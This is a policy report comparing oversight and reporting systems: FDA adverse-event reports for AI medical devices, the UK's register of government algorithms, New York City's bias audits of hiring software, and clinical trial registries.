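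Three manufacturers, Becton Dickinson, Medtronic and Dentsply, sent 54.8% of the late reports. Many came in large batches, as Tesla's late crash reports did. The maker of one glucose monitor filed some of its reports on time throughout the period, but filed all the late ones in the month it recalled the device, too late to warn anyone. The researchers note that some delays may reflect the time manufacturers take to verify events, but the regulation makes no allowance for this.

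Some manufacturers also group many events into one report. According to Kenner's *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (2026), the FDA announced in 2019 that it had ended a programme under which companies sent quarterly spreadsheets, but it let summary reporting continue through exemptions it never made public. Alyssa Zhou and colleagues examined 6,308 summary reports from July 2019 to June 2025, which covered 159,503 events. HealthDay's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reports Often Incomplete, Inaccurate* (2026) reports that 55% of the summaries missed the 30-day deadline and 57% identified no problem with the device or its use. In 423 summaries, the manufacturer entered "1" as the number of events, which left 11,902 events out of the count.

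Ren and colleagues found that 552 of the 903 AI devices they studied qualified for a scheme that lets manufacturers summarise certain malfunctions together. This saves work on repetitive minor faults, but removes the case details an analyst would need to notice that errors mainly affected one group of patients.

### From report to recall

The breathing tube recall began with FDA staff reading reports, but GAO's figures suggest that this is uncommon. Manufacturers identified the problem in 96% of the 3,934 device recalls between October 2019 and September 2024, and the FDA identified it in 145, or 4%. FDA inspectors found some of those 145 problems on site rather than through reports. The FDA asked for one further recall and has not ordered one since 1992. The count may understate the influence of the reports, because a company that has filed them knows that the FDA can read them and may decide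 to act first.

Inspectors also found events that should have been in the database. In 2023 an FDA inspector found that a manufacturer had never reported that its warming blanket burned patients. ProPublica reported that Philips received thousands of complaints about its breathing machines without notifying the FDA before it recalled the machines.

Ren and colleagues provide the best evidence on AI devices. They compared recalls with MAUDE and with safety notices that manufacturers publish through 18 European regulators. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices by August 2024, half of them within about 15 months of authorisation.

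| Where a problem with the device appeared | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 (17%) |
| European safety notices only | 25 | 7 (28%) |
| Both | 16 | 8 (50%) |
| Neither | 826 | 22 (3%) |

Devices with a MAUDE report were much more likely to be recalled, so the reports carry information about risk. But 29 of the 43 recalled devices had no MAUDE report, so their manufacturers must have learned of the problems some other way. Ren and colleagues recorded whether a report existed but not whether it came before the recall, so the other 14 recalls may not have started with a report either. There appears to be no public record of an AI device being recalled because an FDA official noticed a pattern in MAUDE.

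The most common problems among the recalled devices concerned how people used them. Reports coded "insufficient information" were also a warning sign, as manufacturers recalled nine of the 18 devices that had one. The numbers are small and the estimates uncertain, but an analyst might reasonably treat such a report as a reason to call the manufacturer.

FDA officials told GAO that they had too few staff to oversee recalls properly, and that the agency had missed its three-month goal for closing them. GAO recommended that the health department work out what staff the FDA needs, and the department agreed. GAO did not measure how long the FDA takes to read adverse-event reports.

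### A new database and the same reports

In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single platform to replace seven databases, including MAUDE. Commissioner Marty Makary said the old "clunky systems" had created "blind spots" in the agency's monitoring. The FDA planned to move device reports to AEMS by the end of May. *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)* (Chen, 2026), a trade guide from early June, treats MAUDE as replaced.

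The old search tool covered only the previous ten years and returned at most 500 records per search, according to Emergo by UL, a consultancy. *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, predicts that AEMS will offer device reports back to 1986 and draw charts from them. But it also says that the launch does not change what companies must file, and that the accompanying coding changes withdraw some country and event codes. Analysts will be able to find reports more easily, but the reports on AI devices will have the same gaps.

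Separately, the FDA published draft guidance in January 2025 that encouraged manufacturers to plan how they would monitor AI devices after sale. In September 2025 it asked for public comment on how to measure these devices' performance in real use, including how to detect drift. Neither step requires manufacturers to report a drop in accuracy.

### Which faults a general AI reporting system would cure

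*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AIES conference on AI ethics, proposes a US reporting system for AI harms. Companies would initially have to report a narrow set of severe events, while others could report lesser harms voluntarily. The law would protect companies that reported promptly and openly, and officials would revise the list of reportable events as they learned more. Medical device failures would go through the FDA's existing channels.

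MAUDE already has several of these features, including compulsory reports from manufacturers, voluntary reports from everyone else, and public access. Reporting AI failures to it would therefore do little to fix blank fields or wrong categories. Legal protection might get some late reports filed sooner, but three manufacturers account for more than half of them, so enforcement looks more promising. Everhart and colleagues suggest that the FDA use its existing powers, from seizing products to criminal prosecution, and publish a list of the worst offenders.

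A narrow threshold that required reports only of severe harm might make matters worse for devices. Of the AI device reports that Babic and colleagues studied, 91% were malfunctions, including WAVE's missed alerts, and such a rule could have made most of those reports voluntary. Gailmard and colleagues argue that a narrow threshold would protect agencies from too many minor reports, which is a fair concern when millions arrive each year.

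The proposal better addresses who reads the reports. It recommends partnerships with universities and cites a project called RADAR, whose researchers detected serious side effects of drugs sooner than the FDA did alone. Regular revision of the reporting rules would also let the FDA add categories for AI. But someone would still have to recognise an event before reporting it, as Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge.

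To address drift more directly, Babic and colleagues would have manufacturers tell the FDA every three months about significant changes to a device's training data or to the conditions in which people use it. Manufacturers would also check whether similar patients get similar results. Babic and colleagues acknowledge that a manufacturer may not know that a hospital's patients have changed. Everhart and colleagues would reduce the FDA's reliance on manufacturers by adding each device's unique identifier to insurance claims and electronic health records. Researchers could then count how many patients an AI device had assessed and, where the records include the eventual diagnosis, how often it had been wrong.

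## The United Kingdom's register of government algorithms

Under the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), government bodies file records intended for the public and anyone who scrutinises the government on the public's behalf, whereas in the AI cases so far, companies file and officials read. Each record describes one algorithmic tool that a public body uses, such as a chatbot or a program that scores benefit claims. It includes the body's own account of the tool's risks, but it is not an incident report.

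The idea gained momentum in 2020, after Covid stopped school exams and the government used an algorithm to estimate grades. According to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, the algorithm unfairly favoured pupils at private schools, and secrecy made controversies of this kind worse. The government published the Standard in November 2021 as a voluntary scheme. The Government Digital Service, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), now runs it.

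### The form and the bodies that must complete it

The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* has two tiers, and the more detailed parts are for specialists such as researchers and journalists. *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (Arriagada and Garrido, 2024) compared the UK register with similar ones in Chile and the EU and found that the UK records had between 37 and 72 fields, most at least a paragraph long. The fields cover who owns the tool, why the public body uses it, how it affects decisions, what data it relies on, and what could go wrong. The body's staff spend weeks or months on a draft. The ATRS team then checks it for gaps and unclear passages and publishes it on GOV.UK.

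The government made the Standard compulsory for central government on 6 February 2024. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) set out the detailed rules ten months later. Seventeen large departments were covered first, including the Home Office, the Treasury and the tax authority. The second phase covers the remaining departments, and their attached public bodies that provide frontline services or regularly deal with the public. Filing is voluntary for councils and police forces, and DSIT's *Response* to a freedom-of-information request in September 2024 listed only two police records.

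A tool belongs on the register if it significantly influences decisions that affect the public, or if it interacts with the public directly. The duty applies once a tool reaches the pilot stage, and it depends on how a body uses the tool rather than on the technology. Software that turns handwriting into text is out of scope if a department uses it to digitise an archive, but in scope if it reads application forms, because people whose handwriting it misreads could lose a service. Models that only forecast demand or inform general policy are usually out of scope.

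The exemptions follow freedom-of-information law. Officials publish whatever they would release if someone formally requested the full record. For most sensitive tools this means a vaguer entry, such as one giving the type of data instead of the exact source. If officials would refuse to confirm that the tool exists, they publish nothing. The government expects such cases to be rare, but outsiders cannot check, because they cannot tell whether a missing tool was withheld or forgotten. The policy also warns departments against using commercial confidentiality too broadly, and tells them to make clear to suppliers from the start that records will be public.

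The requirement is not set in law, and there is no fine for ignoring it. Ian Murray, a DSIT minister, told Parliament in February 2026 that before a team receives money for a tool within the rules, it must commit to publishing a record (his answer is reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments*, 2026). DSIT's controls on digital spending therefore give it some influence over new tools, but they require only a promise to publish, and a tool that needs no new money may never be checked. A separate commitment for government digital teams is weaker, since the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* lets a department either publish a record or show how it plans to.

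### From seven records to 125

The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, examined the Standard just as it became compulsory. According to Computer Weekly, it found in March 2024 that the register held seven records and that only eight of the 32 organisations that answered a question about compliance said they were "always or usually compliant". The register then barely grew for most of the year. It had passed 70 records by July 2025, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025).

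| Date | Records on the register | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 7 | Computer Weekly, citing the National Audit Office |
| November 2024 | 9 | Arriagada and Garrido |
| January 2025 | 33 | Parliament's Public Accounts Committee |
| February 2025 | 47 | Computer Weekly |
| May 2025 | 59 | Government Digital Service |
| July 2025 | More than 70 | Ministerial answer |
| April 2026 | 125 | *Designing transparency for government AI* |

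The total a minister gave in November 2025, just over 36 according to Parallel Parliament, does not fit the other official figures. It may be an old count of a single batch, because the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) had described 36 recent records that May, 26 from central government and ten from devolved and local bodies. The totals include records like those in this batch from bodies that did not have to file, so they overstate progress on compulsory filing.

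The government aimed to publish, by the end of 2025, a record for every tool that departments had identified by March 2025 as covered by the rules. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that it succeeded. But the target was narrower than the mandate. It left out tools that departments adopted after March and any they had failed to identify. It also left out the public bodies attached to departments, such as the prison and probation service, which may use algorithms to make decisions about people with little power to contest them.

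Nobody outside government can say what share of the tools the 125 records represent, and the government may not know either. When an MP asked how many AI tools departments were using, Murray replied that no single compulsory mechanism counts them all. Eleven days earlier, when asked about a register of AI systems across government, he had pointed to the ATRS, in an answer that Parallel Parliament also reproduces.

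Rough independent evidence suggests a large gap between AI use and registration, at least in the early years. The Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025) cites the auditors' survey of 87 public bodies, 37% of which had deployed AI. That is about 32 bodies, compared with seven records on the register. Even if each record had come from a different body, most bodies using AI would have had none. However, some of their tools would not have qualified, and filing was voluntary when they answered the survey.

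In early 2025 Luke Charters, a member of the committee, contrasted 33 records with "hundreds of AI contracts". The department's top official, Sarah Munby, did not dispute the comparison. The number of contracts is a poor estimate of the number of missing records, because one contract can cover several tools or none that qualify, and a tool that a department builds itself may have no contract. Lists of named tools are better evidence. *Most Australian government agencies aren't transparent about how they use AI*, from ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, reported after the register had begun to grow that many high-risk systems known to UK civil society groups were still missing.

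At the same hearing, Charters asked about one such gap, software that the Department for Work and Pensions used on letters from benefit claimants, which can contain health details. Munby said twice that the tool was not yet on the register but was "coming on", according to the Public Accounts Committee transcript. The press had covered the tool extensively before the department had filed.

### Why departments were slow

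Munby told the committee that records take time to prepare and that the Standard had not been compulsory for long. A member of the ATRS team explained more specifically to Arriagada and Garrido that the team treats a record as a communications product, like a press release, so the department's press office, lawyers, policy staff and senior managers may all have to approve it. Each organisation has its own procedure, and the people seeking approval are often too junior to speed it up. Officials also said that publishing some information could endanger national security or help people cheat a system, but the team thought the Standard already allowed for these risks.

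Peter Kyle, then the secretary of state responsible, told the Guardian in November 2024 that the public sector "hasn't taken seriously enough the need to be transparent" about algorithms (quoted in Burges Salmon's *How is AI being used in UK government?*).

Other explanations are inferences that no official statement confirms. Departments probably lacked lists of their own tools, since the rollout had to begin by asking each organisation to map them. But by 2024, according to Arriagada and Garrido, the ATRS team was receiving a mapping report from every ministerial department each quarter. Missing lists could explain a slow start better than they explain why known tools stayed off the register. Suppliers are another likely source of delay, because the exemptions policy has a whole section on them and departments may need their help to fill in the technical fields.

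Fear of criticism is another plausible reason for the delay. A department that clears a record like a press release will consider how newspapers might report it, and campaigners writing in Computer Weekly accused departments of experimenting with algorithms "behind closed doors". But a cautious sign-off process could cause the same delay even if nobody was trying to hide anything.

The Public Accounts Committee emphasised ageing computer systems and a shortage of digital staff as obstacles to adopting AI, not as reasons for late records. Old systems may have made some fields in the records harder to complete, but a department with fewer working AI tools also has fewer to declare.

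The timing suggests that incentives affected filing more than the form did. The register gained two records in roughly the first nine months of the mandate. The Guardian's coverage and Kyle's admission followed in November 2024, a batch of new records appeared in December, and the committee asked its questions early in 2025. By February the total had reached 47. The Government Digital Service expected its simplified template, version 4, to cut the time that teams spent on redrafting, but it did not release the template until May, after most of the early growth. Some of the December records must have been in preparation for months, so press attention cannot have produced all of them, though it may have sped up their approval.

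The committee asked DSIT to report within six months on which departments were complying. DSIT's follow-up, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2025), is dated 18 November 2025, nearly eight months after the committee's report.

### Who reads the records

No visitor figures for the register appear to be public. In 2024 the ATRS team had no figures of its own and no access to user analytics, and its only feedback tool was the standard GOV.UK "Is this page useful?" box. Arriagada and Garrido found "little evidence of who reads" the records or why. They also noted that other GOV.UK pages did not advertise the register, and that readers could not download the records as a single file. A journalist comparing every department's use of facial recognition would have had to open the pages one at a time.

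The team does not regard a small readership as a failure. One member told Arriagada and Garrido that most people would never read the records in detail. In early research, the member said, members of the public had liked knowing that the information was available, and they expected academics and other experts to check it for them and raise the alarm if something was wrong. A register can reasonably work this way with only a few readers, but the government gives nobody the job of reading it. No official has a duty to consult a record before renewing a tool or deciding a complaint about one, and the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* describes the readers only as "the general public and interested stakeholders".

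Some people have looked at the register. Charters told Munby that he had, and he used the number of records to press her for more. The auditors, the committee and reporters also used the register to show how much was missing. All of this helped to get more records filed, but none of it shows anyone using the content of a record to challenge a particular tool. In the freedom-of-information request about police algorithms, the requester asked DSIT for every record that police forces had submitted, rather than relying on the register. There were two, and both were already on GOV.UK, though the requester may have suspected that there were others.

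Arriagada and Garrido studied three registers and identified officials looking for ideas, academics, journalists and university teachers as users. They did not list regulators or courts. Their evidence was thin, with only nine interviews, but it included one clear case of a register leading to action. A woman from a hospital in Melipilla, Chile, contacted the team behind the Chilean register because she wanted a system like one it described, and she met the university group that had built that system. A university runs the Chilean register, which has short entries and held 101 tools when the UK's held nine. Its team checks visitor numbers about twice a year and has found that most visits follow press coverage.

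Records also need to stay accurate. The EU's catalogue of public-sector technology, which is separate from its planned database of high-risk AI systems, misled one academic, who found during fieldwork that a listed Italian project had never gone beyond a pilot. UK teams are supposed to mark retired tools as retired, but the ATRS team changes a record only when the department reports a change, so an entry can go out of date unnoticed.

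Filing may do some good even if nobody reads the records. People who run these registers told Arriagada and Garrido that developers often discover ethical problems, such as bias, when they have to explain what a tool is for and how they built it. The Government Digital Service said in May 2025 that it would assess during the next year whether existing records achieve the Standard's aims. DSIT has since been studying how public-sector teams deal with the ATRS process, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. That research covers the people who write the records, not those who read them.

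### The Dutch register and the American inventories

The Netherlands opened its national Algorithm Register in December 2022, after a scandal in which the tax authority had wrongly treated thousands of parents claiming childcare benefit as fraudsters, partly by using an automated risk score. Filing was voluntary at first, yet the register held several hundred entries by the end of 2024, when the UK's compulsory one had a few dozen at most. This is probably partly because Dutch municipalities joined in large numbers. Political memory of the scandal may also have prompted filing in a way that Britain's mandate alone did not. Arriagada and Garrido, drawing on GPAI's earlier survey *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (2024), report that few registers outside the Netherlands record whether a human controls the system, although a few in the UK and Brazil do. That field matters to people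 contesting a decision, who need to know whether a human made it.

US federal agencies list many more tools than the UK but say much less about each, as a member of the ATRS team told Arriagada and Garrido. A presidential order of December 2020 required agencies to publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, and Congress later put the duty into law. When the Government Accountability Office checked the inventories in 2023, 20 agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses. Fifteen of those inventories had gaps or errors, and two agencies had listed tools that turned out not to be AI. The audit is now three years old, but the UK has had no close equivalent. The US auditors could check each agency's list against its duty to declare everything, whereas British auditors have mostly had to ask departments whether they think they comply.

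### A proposal to add incidents

A British record describes what a department expects a tool to do but has no place to report what happened when it failed. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, proposed changing this shortly before the general election of July 2024. Shaffer Shane wrote in *AI incident reporting* that news outlets had recorded more than 10,000 AI safety incidents since 2014, and that DSIT lacked up-to-date information about them. Examples from public services included software that wrongly stops benefits, contributes to miscarriages of justice or misjudges exams.

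Shaffer Shane called the government's own tools "low-hanging fruit" and recommended starting with them. DSIT could extend the ATRS with a framework for reporting incidents, send the reports directly to a government body, and possibly publish them. Shaffer Shane also recommended that DSIT ask regulators where the worst gaps were and build up its own staff to investigate incidents, perhaps with a pilot database. Veera Siivonen of the AI governance firm Saidot supported the plan but told ITPro that it would be only a first step.

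The Government Digital Service announced different changes in May 2025. Version 4 of the template has clearer prompts, separates the data used to build a model from the data it handles in use, and works better for large language models and off-the-shelf products. For the following year, the team aimed to finish the outstanding records, extend the rollout to more public bodies, and assess the Standard's impact. Neither the announcement nor the list of aims mentioned incidents. A later international review produced further recommendations, which the government was still considering in spring 2026.

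The proposal improves on the present register because an official body would receive the reports and could act on them. But it would share the register's weaknesses. Departments would decide for themselves whether their tools had failed, and would face no penalty for staying silent. If describing a working tool takes weeks or months of drafting and then clearance by lawyers and the press office, admitting that a tool wrongly stopped someone's benefits would probably take even longer. Incident reports would need a deadline and a way around that process, such as a short first notice to the receiving body, followed by a public version.

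## New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain hiring software to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year and to post the results on their own websites. The law creates no register, and the city holds no full set of the audits. It does set daily fines, unlike the UK's register of government algorithms, which has none. The law dates from 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), no other jurisdiction had previously required bias audits of commercial algorithms.

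### Which tools the law covers

The law covers software that helps employers or employment agencies decide whom to hire or promote, if the software uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI and "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), software meets the "substantially" requirement if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means.

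The law applies if an employer ranks applicants by a software score worth 40%, an interview worth 30% and a work sample worth 30%. If the employer cuts the score to 30% and raises the interview to 40%, the law no longer applies unless the employer uses the score to overrule the other two, even though the software and any bias in it are the same.

Employers must also tell candidates that they use such a tool and what it assesses. Candidates can ask for an alternative, but Wright and colleagues point out that the employer need not offer one unless another law, such as disability law, requires it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation lasting a year would cost at most $547,500. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job posting.

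### The impact ratio

DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) sets out the main calculation. For each sex and each race or ethnicity, the auditor finds the selection rate, the share of that group's applicants whom the tool put through. The auditor then divides this by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate to get the impact ratio. Auditors must also report these figures for combinations of sex and race.

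| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 490 | 245 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Asian | 200 | 90 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Black | 300 | 105 | 35% | 0.70 |
| Native American | 10 | 2 | 20% | 0.40 |

US regulators and courts often treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination, a convention called the four-fifths rule. By that standard, the 0.70 ratio for Black applicants would deserve investigation. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the employer complies by publishing the ratio.

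The auditor could leave out the Native American row, because the city's rules allow this for groups that make up less than 2% of the data. The row's ratio is unreliable, since with ten applicants one more success would raise it from 0.40 to 0.60. But omitting such rows leaves the smallest groups with no published result. In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, employers had omitted 20% of the impact ratios for this reason, mostly for indigenous groups.

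The rules also let an audit exclude data from particular periods if it discloses this. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that auditors largely decide for themselves how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers that use the same vendor's model may pool their data, so a published ratio may reveal little about any one employer. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), whose company sells bias audits, also list data reliability and the coverage of demographic groups among the law's difficulties. Audits do not have to cover age, although the first federal settlement over algorithmic hiring, in 2023, concerned age discrimination.

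### How students searched for the audits

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to look for audits and notices as a job seeker would. The researchers drew 391 employers at random from a list made up mostly of companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates or offered leading internships. Students searched each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles for up to 30 minutes, saving screenshots and links but not submitting applications. The researchers then checked the students' findings, and the consumer organisation Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask what the students had missed. Only 26 employers replied, and their answers added two audits.

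The final count was 18 audits and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had published both in a form that met the researchers' understanding of the law. Some put the material in a page footer, others in a careers FAQ or a downloadable file. Students often ran out of time after clicking through an average of 19 pages in search of an audit.

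The sample leans towards professional jobs, and the search took place only about four months after the law took effect. The search also could not detect notices that employers emailed to people after they applied. These limits matter less for the audits, which the law requires employers to post publicly whether or not anyone applies.

### Why a missing audit was not a breach

The researchers could not estimate how many employers had broken the law. An employer with no audit online might not use hiring software, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that the law did not cover its software. It might also have been waiting for an auditor, have kept the results private, or have posted them where the students did not look. Some of these cases are violations and others are lawful, and an outsider cannot tell them apart. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The 18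 audits cannot be used to calculate a compliance rate because nobody knows how many employers should have posted one.

The ambiguity comes from the definition of a covered tool, which depends on how much weight the employer gives the software. Only the employer knows that, and outsiders have no formal way to challenge its decision about whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that replied to the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer in the study posted a bias audit under a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered. Other employers told job seekers that they did not rely solely on such tools, which does not by itself exempt them from the law.

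Employers also have a financial reason to decide that they are exempt. A low impact ratio could help a private claimant or the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces discrimination law, build a case, and a federal lawsuit can cost far more than the city's fines. No federal body has promised leniency to employers that publish. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.80, which fits this incentive. In a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues learned of one employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.80 in two demographic areas, though it may have stopped using the tool.

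The law may still have changed some behaviour without anyone reading the audits. One employer said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City in order to comply.

### What state auditors found in the same companies

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The state auditors checked the same companies as DCWP and compared the results, so the review is rare direct evidence of how a regulator examined evaluation records. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, describes the method more fully than DLA Piper's account. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a consultancy that advises employers on these audits and gains business from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper gives the same main figures.

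The state auditors interviewed staff at DCWP, the city's Office of Technology and Innovation and its human rights commission, read DCWP's procedures, and placed test calls to 311, the city's public helpline. They also re-examined DCWP's review of 32 companies that had published bias audits. DCWP had no registry to search, so it had relied on lists published by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, to find those companies.

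DCWP found one case of non-compliance among the 32 companies. The state auditors found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the companies' audits, the independence of their auditors, the data and methods, and how the companies posted the results. None has been tested in a hearing, and one company may account for several. But even if only five were real, DCWP would have missed most of them. All 32 companies had published something, so we can't tell from this comparison how many others had hidden an audit or never commissioned one.

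DCWP had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews and could consult the technology office. According to DLA Piper, it used neither when deciding whether companies had broken the law. In June 2025, its then commissioner told the City Council that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to fill the gap (Mayuga 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The lack of expertise and resources helps explain why the reviews were weak, but not why staff left the workbook unused or did not ask the technology office, which had already advised DCWP on the rules.

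The complaint system worked no better. Of the test calls about hiring tools, 75% never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to complain to the employer in question. The city's system did not log most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools, and DCWP's website did not explain how to file one. Mayuga had told the Council that DCWP had received few complaints, but DCWP had not looked into why. The low number is weak evidence of compliance, because most test calls never reached DCWP and job seekers often cannot tell whether software assessed them or whether the law covers that software.

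DCWP also relied on complaints more than it had to. Wright and colleagues had understood the law to give DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the state auditors concluded that it could do so but rarely did. The auditors searched EEOC cases and complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, for companies that might use covered tools. DCWP had not routinely followed such leads or checked whether employers had renewed their yearly audits.

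### The city's reply and the changes of 2026

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. According to Timko and Schmidt, it promised clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking, consultation with the technology office, checks on yearly audits, and interviews and demonstrations of tools where needed. It declined to research the low number of complaints, to set up a way of finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all 17 potential violations, though it might look at some. The accepted changes should improve how DCWP handles the cases that reach it, but its refusals left it with little means of finding others.

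Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the FTC, then became the department's commissioner under Mayor Zohran Mamdani. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. In September, Levine announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists with an initial budget of $4 million. DCWP also warned companies against harmful uses of algorithms on workers, and in October it proposed a rule that would stop them from blaming their technology for breaches of consumer law.

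DCWP can take on large companies. Also in September, it announced a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over workers' pay. WilmerHale reports that the settlement includes a platform for workers to send trip data directly to the agency. DCWP receives no comparable data under Local Law 144. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* describes Levine's strategy in October as emphasising existing laws, but no penalty under Local Law 144 appears to be public.

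The City Council has done more about the city's own software, passing bills in November 2025 to create an office that would audit city agencies' AI tools and publish a list of those it had assessed (New York City Council, *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office*, 2025). For hiring tools, *Local Law 25 of 2026* (New York City Council, 2026) orders a study of their effects on employees. The study may produce better evidence, but it is not a registry.

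### Whether a central registry would have helped

A registry would have given DCWP its own list of audits, which staff could have sorted by date so they could write to every employer whose yearly audit had lapsed. Audits that employers deleted from their websites would have stayed on file, and a standard format, which Wright and colleagues recommend, would have made missing figures easy to spot. The department already contacts businesses directly when it knows whom it regulates. In February 2026 it sent compliance notices to more than 270 registered employment agencies in a week, according to DCWP (2026). That campaign was about the exploitation of job seekers, not software, but Local Law 144 also applies to employment agencies, and Wright and colleagues had found no audits from any.

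The 32 companies are the best evidence against expecting much from a registry. DCWP had their audits and still found only one problem where the state auditors found 17. A database of the same documents would not have made staff use the workbook or call the technology office. An employer that considered itself exempt would have filed nothing, and its missing entry would have been as hard to interpret as a missing audit on its website. A searchable collection would also help claimants' lawyers find low ratios, giving employers with poor results another reason to claim exemption.

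A registry alone would probably have exposed lapsed audits and changed little else. It would do more if every sizeable employer had to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool. The department could then penalise employers that filed nothing and investigate doubtful statements. Wright and colleagues give priority to redefining the covered tools to include any software that scores or ranks job seekers, regardless of how much weight the employer says it gives the result. Two employers with the same software would then have the same duty, and an official who knew a vendor's customers could tell which audits were missing.

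Neither reform would make a bad result unlawful in itself. Illinois, by contrast, has prohibited employers since January 2026 from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, according to the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). A New York official who found a ratio of 0.40 in a complete registry could check under Local Law 144 that the employer had calculated and posted it correctly. Acting on the hiring itself would require another law, and probably another agency.

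## Clinical trial registries and who checks them

New York officials cannot tell which hiring audits are missing, because they do not know which employers are required to have one. Medical researchers largely avoid this problem because the organisers of a clinical trial, which measures a treatment's effects on people, are supposed to enter it in a public registry before the first patient joins. Results are due later for many trials, so the registry shows which of them have not reported. The largest registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, belongs to the US National Library of Medicine. It opened in 2000 and is the longest-running registry of evaluations among the nine cases.

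ClinicalTrials.gov was originally meant to help patients with serious illnesses find trials of experimental drugs, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (Califf, Cutler and colleagues, 2025), a paper by a former FDA commissioner and three FDA officials. Registration later took on other purposes, including exposing unpublished trials. Researchers are less likely to publish a trial that failed, so doctors who read only the journals will think a treatment works better than it does.

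Registries were also meant to expose changes to a trial's goals. Before a trial starts, its researchers choose a primary outcome, the main result by which they will judge the treatment. Suppose they choose deaths from heart disease, find no difference, and then write a paper about a fall in hospital visits. The fall may be due to chance. If researchers test a useless drug on 20 independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is about 64%. Readers can't know to discount the result unless they know which outcome the researchers chose first. *Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process* (Mathieu, Chan and Ravaud, 2013) cites two earlier studies that compared trial plans with the published papers and found that the primary outcomes differed in 40% and 62% of cases.

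### Why researchers register

In 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include some of the leading medical journals, made registration a condition of publication. Its journals would consider a trial that began on or after 1 July 2005 "only if registration occurred before the first patient was enrolled". Researchers who skipped a short online form could lose the chance to publish years of work in leading journals. An editor could easily enforce the rule by asking for a registration number and checking its date.

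The US law that later made registration compulsory cannot explain most of the registry's growth. ClinicalTrials.gov held more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, but an FDA analysis that Califf and colleagues cite found that the law appeared to cover fewer than 15% of those started between January 2017 and January 2023. The journals' rule is probably an important reason the others were registered, though some funders also require registration, and listing a trial helps to recruit patients.

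Researchers have been less careful about when they register trials and what they write in the entries. Mathieu and Ravaud had earlier checked 323 published trials with other colleagues and found that researchers had registered only 147 (45.5%) before the trial ended and with a clearly defined primary outcome. Later figures are better. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (2025) found that researchers had registered 64% of 1,091 trials before they began. Researchers registered many of the others too late to prove what they had originally planned.

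### Results that never arrive

The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 required sponsors, the organisations that start and control trials, to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov for certain trials of drugs and medical devices. The law exempts the first small safety trials of drugs and feasibility studies of devices. Results are generally due within a year of the last patient's final check for the primary outcome. A sponsor seeking approval for a new product, or for a new use of an existing one, can postpone the deadline by up to a year.

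Companies and universities disagreed for years about which trials the law covered. A regulation that settled most of these disagreements took effect in January 2017, and the first results under it were due a year later.

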